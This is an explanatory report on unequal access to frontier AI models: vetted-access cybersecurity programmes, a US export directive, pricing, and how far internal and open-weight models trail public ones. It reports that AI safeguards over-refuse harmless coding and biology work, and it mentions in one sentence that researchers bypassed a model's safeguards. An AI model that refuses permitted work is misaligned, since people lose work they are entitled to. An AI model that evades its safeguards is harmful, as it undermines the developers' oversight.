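# Unequal access to the most capable AI: what it could do to markets and workers

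## What is the scenario, and where does the idea come from?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence do not give everyone the same access to it. Anyone can use some of their models, free or for a fee. Others are available only to organisations the developer has approved, and some are used only inside the company. Researchers and writers have worried about what would happen if these differences grew large. In their scenario, a small group keeps the most capable AI for itself and its favoured users and releases weaker versions to everyone else. The group then uses its advantage to take over one line of business after another, and the people who did that work lose their pay and influence.

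The scenario has four links, and each of them can fail:

1. Developers withhold their best frontier models. (A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time.) They may be unable to afford this, because they need the revenue, or a rival may release something just as good.
2. The holders of these models use them for workflow automation: they hand AI a whole chain of tasks, such as processing an insurance claim from receipt to payment, where earlier they used it for single steps. This breaks down if AI does most of the chain well and one step badly, or if the law requires a human signature.
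3. With lower costs or better products, the holders take over markets. Customers may prefer a supplier they know, though, and for many jobs a slightly weaker model is good enough.
4. Workers lose income and bargaining power. They may keep both if other work appears quickly enough, or if governments tax the winners and share out the proceeds.

A scenario that depends on four steps can sound more likely than it is. If each step had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four happening would be about 6% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Nobody has measured the real probabilities, and they could be far higher. But workers can also lose out when one of the steps doesn't happen. If a developer sold everyone a model that did a clerk's work for a tenth of a clerk's wage, clerks would lose their jobs even though nobody had been denied access to the model.

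Much depends on how capable the AI is and how much of it is available. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do essentially all economically valuable mental work. A company with AGI could try to automate almost any office work, whereas a company with a good coding model can automate mainly programming. The company with AGI would still need compute, meaning the chips, and the time on them, used to train and run AI models. Compute used to serve customers is not available for the company's own purposes.

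### Public, vetted-access and internal models

A public model is one that anyone can use, free or for a fee, usually with safeguards that block some requests. In most cases, the developer runs the model on its own computers and can change or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the learned parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download the model and run it indefinitely.

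Selling access to a model also exposes it to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A follower can copy part of a leader's capability this way, and developers also distil their own models to make cheaper ones. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. One of them, a doctoral student, expected companies to withhold their largest model, partly for fear that others would distil it, and to distil it themselves into the cheaper models they sell.

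A vetted-access model is open only to organisations that its developer or a government has approved. Developers released some of their strongest models this way in 2026, and the usual reason is security. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the choice between public release and early release to defenders as a game between a defender and an attacker. Public release gives both of them the newest model, while early release to the defender leaves the attacker one generation behind. In the calibrated version of the game, the head start lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26 and raises the defender's welfare score from −13.22 to −9.47. The inputs came from a panel of language models and the score has no natural unit, so the numbers are best read as a worked illustration. Still, the result suggests that unequal access can be useful, because the defender benefited mainly from the access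 gap, the difference between what a privileged user and an ordinary user can use on the same day, and much less from the absolute level of the newest model. But a bank with early access for finding holes in its software may also have early access for everything else it does.

An internal model is one that its developer uses but has not offered to outsiders, though usage varies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects definitions that cover only models exclusive to the developer. It calls a model "internally deployed" whenever a lab uses it for privileged tasks, even if the public can use it too, and calls the exclusive ones "unreleased". The distinction matters because an access gap could exist even when a company's staff and customers use the same model, if staff run it with fewer safeguards, more compute and permission to act on the company's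 own systems.

Internal use also escapes a check that public release brings, since companies often fix visible problems once users run into them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that if a company uses its best systems internally to speed up AI research, choices that no outsider can examine also shape the next public model.

### Capability, ownership and markets

Discussions of the scenario often fail to distinguish three kinds of concentration. A few actors may have the most capable AI, a few may own the AI companies and data centres, and a few may dominate the markets where AI is useful. These groups overlap, but an actor can belong to one without belonging to the others.

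A company can have the most capable AI in its field without controlling a market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives as a possible example of internal use the work of Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs with AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structures of biological molecules. Having a better version of AlphaFold than anyone else has not given them control of the market for medicines. Owning part of an AI company is different from both having its technology and controlling a market. A state investment fund with stakes in several AI companies collects part of the profits of each, but it cannot use their unreleased models and sells nothing itself. Nvidia dominates the sale of AI chips without having the best AI model.

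These problems need different remedies, because releasing a model widely does not change who owns the data centres, and breaking up a dominant seller does not give others access to the best model.

Some writers expect the three to merge anyway. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe a loop in which more data gives a company better models, which attract more users, who supply more data. They accept that a state could end up with the power instead of a company, through surveillance and automated administration. They also expect unemployment to add to the concentration of power, because people who lose economic leverage also lose political influence. They think this concentration would be nearly impossible to reverse. That holds only if whoever leads in AI stays ahead, and the record on this is mixed, as the outcome of a 2023 prediction shows.

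### From a secret AI to a forecast

The best-known early version of the scenario is fiction. The physicist Max Tegmark opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story, and *AGI achieved internally* (Thompson, 2023) reprints a shortened version with notes. A group inside a company, the Omegas, secretly builds an AI called Prometheus that excels at programming other AI systems. Prometheus redesigns itself repeatedly during one Friday. The Omegas then use thousands of false names to put it to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks such as transcribing audio. They earn more than two dollars for every dollar they spend on cloud computing. Their money doubles every eight hours until, at about a million dollars a day, they risk attracting attention.

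So the Omegas start a media company and sell animated series, which bring in more than $100 million a day after three months. Front companies around the world then sell batteries, solar panels and drugs, and the public does not know that they all have the same owner. Their robots gradually replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, retail and farming. Throughout, the Omegas sell what Prometheus makes but never access to Prometheus itself.

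At the end of the story, many of the displaced workers get new jobs because the Omegas' companies pay them to work on community projects. Support for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, collapses because the Omegas in effect already provide one. Many people keep an income but lose their bargaining power. The plot depends heavily on the assumptions that the Omegas have no close rival and that their AI leaps ahead in a day. Neither has held for the real industry so far.

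By 2023 the idea had become a prediction about real companies. A commenter on *My AI predictions 2023 2026*, an October 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, forecast that within three years the top labs would generally stop releasing their best models. Suppose one run of a model produces value X and costs C in computing plus Y in labour, maintenance and risk. The commenter reasoned that once C fell below X − Y, no company would gain by letting anyone else use the model, and expected this to happen in late 2024.

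Another reader objected that if every run makes money, customers will pay for runs, so the company should sell as many as it can. The objection is sound, because the inequality shows that running the model is profitable but not who should run it. If P is the price a customer would pay and L is what the company loses by giving a rival a useful tool or helping it learn, the company should keep a run for itself only when X − Y is greater than P − L. An airline already has aircraft and passengers, so it may get more out of a run than an AI company could, and P may well exceed X. The case for withholding then depends on L. The commenter replied with a reason of this kind, that competitors could test a released model and train on its outputs, and added that users might break the safeguards of a very capable model and misuse it.

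Three years later, parts of the prediction have come true. Developers have stronger models in house than the ones they sell. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones, a figure that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* cites in its updated text. The researchers interviewed by Field, Douglas and Krueger gave reasons for withholding models that included the commenter's worries about copying and misuse. Some of the strongest models of 2026 also went to approved organisations first.

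But the prediction was wrong about "as a rule" and about the date. Late 2024 passed without any such change, and developers still sell models close to their best. A two-month lag is shorter than the six months that OpenAI reported spending on safety work and refinement before it released GPT-4 in 2023, although AI may well advance more in two months of 2026 than it did in six months then. Other developers also gained on the leaders of 2023. When the post's author reviewed the predictions after fifteen months, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, was already beating GPT-4 on most benchmarks. On one mathematics test, it scored 90.2% against GPT-4's 52.9%.

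*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published that April, gives a more careful version of the idea. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month, with rivals three to nine months behind. OpenBrain first uses a model called Agent-1 internally, where it speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by half. The company releases Agent-1 once competitors have matched its previous public model. In January 2027, OpenBrain keeps the next model, Agent-2, internal. Only the immediate team, the company's leadership and security staff, a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do. With Agent-3, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month. In July, as rivals approach the level OpenBrain had reached in January, the company releases Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper.

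In this scenario, competition forces OpenBrain to release a model, as sceptics of withholding would expect, but it releases only a weaker version. The gap keeps widening because OpenBrain uses its best model to build the next one. The company has promised to show Britain's AI safety institute its models before deployment, but it takes "deployment" to mean external deployment only, so the institute isn't told about models used only inside the company. The scenario's account of jobs conflicts with the four-link chain. While Agent-2 and Agent-3 stay private, officials see some breathing room before any job losses, and the hiring of new programmers nearly stops only when the cheap public model arrives. Kokotajlo and his co-authors offered the scenario as one possible future. They called 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, gave later dates as their median estimates, and in July 2025 moved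 their median for fully automated coding to a year and a half later.

By then many AI researchers held similar expectations. Of the 25 whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research models for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would publicly deploy models that can do AI research, half expected the models to stay internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on governments. The group was small and self-selected. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found ten of their participants through personal networks and recommendations.

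### How experts rank the risk

A larger group of experts has rated how much harm concentrated power could do. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in which they claimed expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030.

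Eighty of them claimed expertise in the item labeled "power centralization". It covers the possibility that AI puts power and wealth into fewer hands, especially those of people and organisations that own the strongest systems or can use them, so that the benefits are shared unfairly and inequality grows.

| Measure | Result for "power centralization" |
|---|---|
| Mean severity, if current practices continue | 3.47 out of 5, fourth of 24 risks |
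| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, if current practices continue | 18% (95% interval 12% to 25%) |
| Same, with pragmatic countermeasures | 11% |
| Share of experts naming it among their top three concerns | 23.5%, second of 24 risks |

The three risks above it on severity (dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the four are nearly tied. The top-three question is probably a better guide to general opinion, because all the experts could answer it and specialists may rate their own subject highly. Only weapons and cyberattacks got more votes on that question, at 26.8%.

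The 18% could cover outcomes of very different severity. "Catastrophic" on this scale could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, or a worldwide slide into lasting authoritarian rule, the kind of danger that the research group Forethought examined in its report on AI-enabled coups. One expert, commenting on the separate item about inequality and unemployment, calculated that a million software engineers on $100,000 a year would reach the financial threshold by losing one year's pay, even in a future that went well overall. Saeri and colleagues also caution that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters do.

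The item combines capability, ownership and inequality but does not mention withholding models, so an expert could rate it as severe while expecting every model to be sold to the public. One participant's evidence for centralisation was that ten companies, most of them now AI companies, make up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. That figure is based on share prices and does not show who can use which model.

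## Who can use the strongest models today, and who decides?

Any paying customer can now use Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5.2, which is available only to vetted users, is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5.2 refuses some work in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone who needs that work done has to apply for approval. The arrangement is recent. In April 2026, Anthropic offered its best model only to about 50 organisations. In June, it switched off the next one for everybody because of a US government order.

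Access to the strongest models has depended on four things: security vetting, nationality, price and usage limits, and personal connection to a developer. Developers set the vetting rules, prices and usage limits, and decide what their own staff may use. The US government set the rule on nationality.

### The April list and how it grew

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. One flaw it found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic wanted the organisations behind important software to fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools, so it gave the model only to members of a programme called Project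 Glasswing.

Eleven outside partners joined at the launch. Seven were large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom. The other four were the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and it let open-source maintainers apply for access. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so participants at first paid little or nothing for a model that others could not buy.

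The list included Google and Microsoft, competitors that develop their own AI models. A company that mainly wanted to keep its best model from rivals would have chosen different partners.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. A successful attack on the software of any of them could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet security requirements before it got the model.

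This test favours large organisations. A community bank or a rural hospital may need the help just as much, but a break-in there would not affect 100 million people. Anthropic accepted that the list was far too short and wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

The expansion brought the total to about 200 groups, and Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The company's two announcements name only the 11 launch partners. More is known about the countries involved. A Financial Times report, relayed in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, listed 14 that are friendly to the United States, including Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

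On April 30, OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to verified defenders under a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI had earlier criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted in the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026).

OpenAI also requires approved customers to cover the damages if they break the programme's rules and a third party suffers. The liability limits in its ordinary contract do not apply. A large bank can bear that risk more easily than a consultancy with three employees.

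### June: the government steps in

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. The public got access to a model of this class nine weeks after the April announcement.

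It kept the model for three days. On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive, an order governments use to keep sensitive technology from reaching foreigners. The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the ban included the company's own foreign employees.

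Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, although the directive did not require it to cut off Americans. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic found that weaker public models could do the same things. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and that this order did not meet that standard.

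Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to a set of vetted US organisations on June 26. The government lifted the export controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic was then still coordinating with the government over restoring Mythos 5 to its other domestic and foreign partners, so the government still had a say in who could use the model after its formal order had ended.

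During the 19 days without Fable 5, Glasswing members could still use Mythos Preview because the directive named only the two newest models. The public had to go back to weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

On the day the government allowed Mythos 5 to return, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI had shown officials the models and its release plans, and the officials asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI gave the government the partners' names but did not publish them. About 20 partners had access to the models before the general release on July 9.

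In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It still followed the process because it considered this the best route to a wide release within weeks.

The preview also delayed access to models that were far from the frontier. Terra was about as good as GPT-5.5, which the public already had, and half the price, but customers had to wait two weeks for it. Even Sol, the strongest of the three, had not crossed the "Critical" threshold for cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework.

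### How the gate works now

Anthropic widened access in stages after June. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic made the model's cybersecurity abilities available to more defenders, partly through security companies' products. The company also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for people who repair open-source software.

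In October, Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program to applicants at three levels and moved existing Glasswing members into the highest level. It added Mythos 5.2 to the programme in November. Life scientists apply through a separate programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Public users of Fable encounter the restrictions as refusals. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange for signs of dangerous cybersecurity work and block plainly harmful requests. They also block ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security holes, which could come from a defender or an attacker.

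The safeguards also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the stricter classifier it trained after the June order blocks harmless requests even more often during routine coding. When the safeguards block a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8.

Most security work doesn't require approval. Any customer can use a public model to review code, repair known flaws and sort through security alerts. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* covers people whose work the model's safeguards keep interrupting.

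| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, building offensive tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

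Every level includes Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's product page says the model is open to vetted organisations, but the programme's rules also admit individuals to Defense Access. An independent researcher with an ordinary paid subscription can apply with a passport or driving licence, may have to take a live selfie, and should hear back in about two days. In April, the same person would have had to maintain open-source software or work for one of about 50 organisations. Under an earlier version of the programme, Claude blocked the work of AppSec Santa's writer in the morning, and Anthropic approved the writer's application that afternoon.

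An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number and describe its security work. It must also attest that it protects its accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require a phishing-resistant form of this authentication.

Red Team Access is harder to get. An organisation must use company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing network traffic and run background checks on staff. An established testing firm can prove itself with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been in business for at least a year, have at least two testers with professional certificates and show evidence of recent work for a client. These requirements are reasonable for anyone who wants to build attack tools, but they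 favour firms that already have customers.

An applicant for Specialized Access must list the tasks it cannot do at the access level below and show that it has authority to test critical systems. Running a power station does not by itself qualify an applicant. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

Some uses remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a bank with Specialized Access faces the same biology restrictions as a member of the public.

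With separate permission, approved security firms can sell Mythos's work but not access to it. Their staff can use the model for a client, but the client may see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers give the model instructions themselves. The firms' position is much like that of the Omegas in Tegmark's story, except that there are many such firms and they compete with one another.

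The access restrictions affect a small part of the economy. An insurer that wants to automate its claims has no programme to apply to, but it doesn't need one, because Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model and the safeguards should rarely interfere with this work. The scenario's first step, in which developers withhold their best models, was fairly accurate for Mythos Preview in April. For the models Anthropic now sells, it is accurate only in cybersecurity and biology. It may still be accurate for internal models, which outsiders cannot apply to use.

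### Who can overrule the developer?

Applicants have few ways to challenge Anthropic's decisions. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the programme's published rules include no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The US government has more influence. By May, it was already examining several companies' models before release. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models early, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. Meta was the only large developer that had not agreed, according to a New York Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

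President Donald Trump issued an executive order on June 2 that covers early access to some AI models. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

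Under the order, the government gets a model first, trusted partners next and everyone else last. The 30 days apply only to the government's early access, and the order sets no limit on how long partners may have the model before the public gets it. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days.

Another part of the order could widen access. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Glasswing's selection test tended to miss organisations of this kind.

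Taking part is voluntary, and the order's section on frontier models states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or pre-approval. Yet ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used other legal powers to bar foreign nationals from a model already on sale. A company deciding whether to refuse a voluntary request has to take that into account. OpenAI began its limited preview two weeks after Anthropic lost its newest models.

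The detailed rules came in August, but the administration kept them private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported some of the contents, citing people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but one of those people said it doesn't clearly define either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models. The public does not know who the trusted partners are.

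Open-weight models are left out of the review, so their makers avoid a possible one-month delay to a launch. But some of these makers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Nolan also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the 30-day review could delay new capabilities and hurt companies that depend on adopting them early. Companies outside the trusted group would all wait equally long, so the damage would come mainly where one of them competes with a trusted partner, such as when a small bank without early access competes with a large bank that has it.

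In September, 28 groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the White House framework for testing AI models. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that national security might justify keeping some parts secret. They worried that first access gives the government "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public", and that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still private the day after the request.

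On September 29, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of supervision: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. None of the reported terms covers who may use a model or when, so a company could comply fully whether it sold its best model to everyone or to nobody. The accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

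### Prices and quotas

Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word, and they charge more for tokens the model produces than for tokens the customer sends. The last column below gives the cost of a job in which the model reads ten million tokens, roughly the length of 75 long books, and writes one million.

| Model and date of price | Reading, per million tokens | Writing, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
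|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April, after free credits | $25 | $125 | $375 |
| Fable 5, June | $10 | $50 | $150 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | $5 | $30 | $80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, June | $1 | $6 | $16 |
| Mythos 5.2, November | $8 | $40 | $120 |
| Mythos 5.2 in fast mode, November | $16 | $80 | $240 |

The restricted model Mythos 5.2 costs about a third of what Mythos Preview did, and less than the public Fable 5 did in June. A small firm can afford to give it one large job, but a company automating its workflows might run a thousand such jobs a day, which would cost $120,000. At these prices, money limits how much a company can use a strong model more than whether it can use one.

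Developers also ration their models, which means they allocate use by approval, priority or quota instead of selling to everyone who will pay. When Fable 5 came back in July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and after that they had to buy extra credits. Max and Ultra, Anthropic's more expensive subscriptions, now have a permanent quota of half the weekly allowance for Fable and Mythos models combined. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan need credits to use Mythos at all.

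Customers can also get much faster answers from the same model if they pay more or if the developer selects them. Anthropic charges double for the fast mode of Mythos 5.2. OpenAI planned to run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, at first only for select customers because capacity was short.

Customers also give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps what they send to Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse. It introduced the same rule for Fable 5 and admitted that the rule had real drawbacks with customers. A hospital or law firm with strict duties of confidentiality may find the rule harder to accept than the price. Some approved customers are exempt, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would keep the stored data under the customer's control.

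### Employees, partners and friends

A developer's own staff usually get a model before any outsider. Anthropic's employees had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before the April announcement. METR reported a two-month lead for internal models, which effectively gives these companies' employees a head start.

The government has also begun to limit AI companies' internal use of their own models. The June directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from Anthropic's foreign employees, who may have helped to build them. The August framework reportedly goes further by limiting all employees' access to a model while the government reviews it. Nolan notes that earlier proposals for governing AI often overlooked internal use. Even if companies follow the rule, they will keep much of their head start, because the government asked for models that are nearly ready to launch, and staff can use them freely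 until the review starts.

Little is known about early access for employees' friends. Neither the Glasswing announcements nor OpenAI's post on GPT-5.6 mentions any, and a company would have little reason to publicise it. Business connections are easier to see. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all launch partners in Glasswing, also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, though they would probably have qualified anyway because much of the world depends on their software. For most of the other organisations given access, outsiders cannot judge whether they would have qualified without such connections, because Anthropic and OpenAI have not named them.

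## How far ahead of the public are the restricted models?

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public one. Approved users of vetted-access models have a large advantage over the public in cybersecurity and biology, and little or none in ordinary office work. Developers' internal models seem to be between three weeks and two months ahead of anything on sale, but few outsiders have seen the evidence for this. A two-month lead is worth much more when AI is improving quickly than when it is improving slowly.

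### Open-weight models

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open-weight and proprietary models in days. He counts from the day customers could first use a proprietary model that scored at least as high as the open-weight model to the day the developer published the open-weight model's weights. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

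| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Summer 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 4, 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 1, 2026 | 175 |

A model's lag grows by one day each day after its release. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, was 93 days behind, with a score of 337. Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, with a score of 323. The leading public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

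Ergo's score matches the one Fable 5 had reached in June, so anyone can now download a model about as capable overall as the one the US government barred foreigners from using that month. The overall score doesn't show whether Ergo is as good at attacking software, which was the government's concern.

Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If internal models are two months ahead of public ones, as METR estimated in May, the best open-weight model is about five months behind the best internal one.

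Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), at the research firm SemiAnalysis, doubt that a single scale can cover several years. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they argue that people design each benchmark to separate the models of the day, and that it stops being useful once developers have improved their models so much that nearly all of them do well on it. They therefore divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. For the first era, they compared Meta's Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 Turbo on tests such as school mathematics problems and short programming exercises. They ran most of the tests themselves, using the software and hardware that people would have used for the open models at release.

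They found that the gap moves in cycles. A leading company pulls ahead with an advance, and then others work out what it did and copy it, partly through distillation. The time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved with each new era.

Three eras give only two comparisons, which is weak evidence of a trend, and SemiAnalysis chose both the eras and the tests. It also set an easier target than Raschka does, because the leading companies have usually released something better by the time an open model matches the first closed model of an era. Raschka's figures show no steady narrowing of the gap, so developers of open models may be copying each new kind of ability faster while staying about as far behind the current leader. A small firm choosing a model today needs Raschka's measure. The SemiAnalysis measure is more useful for judging how long one company could keep a new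 kind of ability to itself.

Both measures depend on developers continuing to publish weights. *Open weights are quietly closing up*, by Alderson, points out that Meta did not publish the weights of its Muse Spark models and that Alibaba increasingly offers new models first, or only, through its own paid service. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo are exceptions.

### Vetted-access models

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 have the same underlying model, so they should differ only where Fable's safeguards interfere. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) suggest where that happens in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GDPx is a set of 206 very hard tasks in eleven fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most. Safeguards sometimes blocked work in three of these fields: cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which is research on making AI behave as its developers intend. In the other eight,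 which include law, finance, chip design and software engineering, an approved user should get no better answers than any other customer.

GPT-6.2 Astra leads the main GDPx ranking with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. The ranking counts refusals as failures. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 10.1% overall but did best in biology, probably because the models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused more of the tasks. A biologist without approval may therefore do better with a weaker model.

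The gap between restricted and public models is probably largest in cybersecurity. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench, which checks whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, a harder test of the same kind, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. Public users have the safeguards switched on, so they will get less capability than these scores indicate. How much less depends on which requests the safeguards block.

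A general index can hide such a jump. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Astra and Sol both scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Anyone who looked only at the index would have concluded that OpenAI had made no progress. A restricted model could likewise have an ordinary average score and still be far ahead in one field.

Vetted users have sometimes had a lead in every field because they got a new model before the public. The clearest case is Mythos Preview, which only approved organisations could use in the nine weeks before Fable 5 went on sale. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that this model brought more than eight months' worth of progress in two months. If that is right, members of Project Glasswing briefly had a very large lead over Anthropic's other customers. The article also cautions that the jump may have been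 a one-off, because Mythos Preview seems to have belonged to a new and larger class of model, and that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its own benchmarks than to those that outsiders run.

Later leads have been much shorter. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that a limited set of organisations would get access on the first day and paying users over the following days.

### Internal models

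The most detailed evidence about internal models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, studied unpublished data and interviewed employees. The assessment covers several models that Anthropic had not released and uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

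Anthropic finished training the newest of these, Model 4, in September or October. It scored 178.6, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). Opus 5.5, which the public could already use, scored 174.5. Scores have recently risen by 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), based on METR's graph. At that pace, the 4.1-point difference is about seven weeks of progress, close to METR's earlier estimate of two months.

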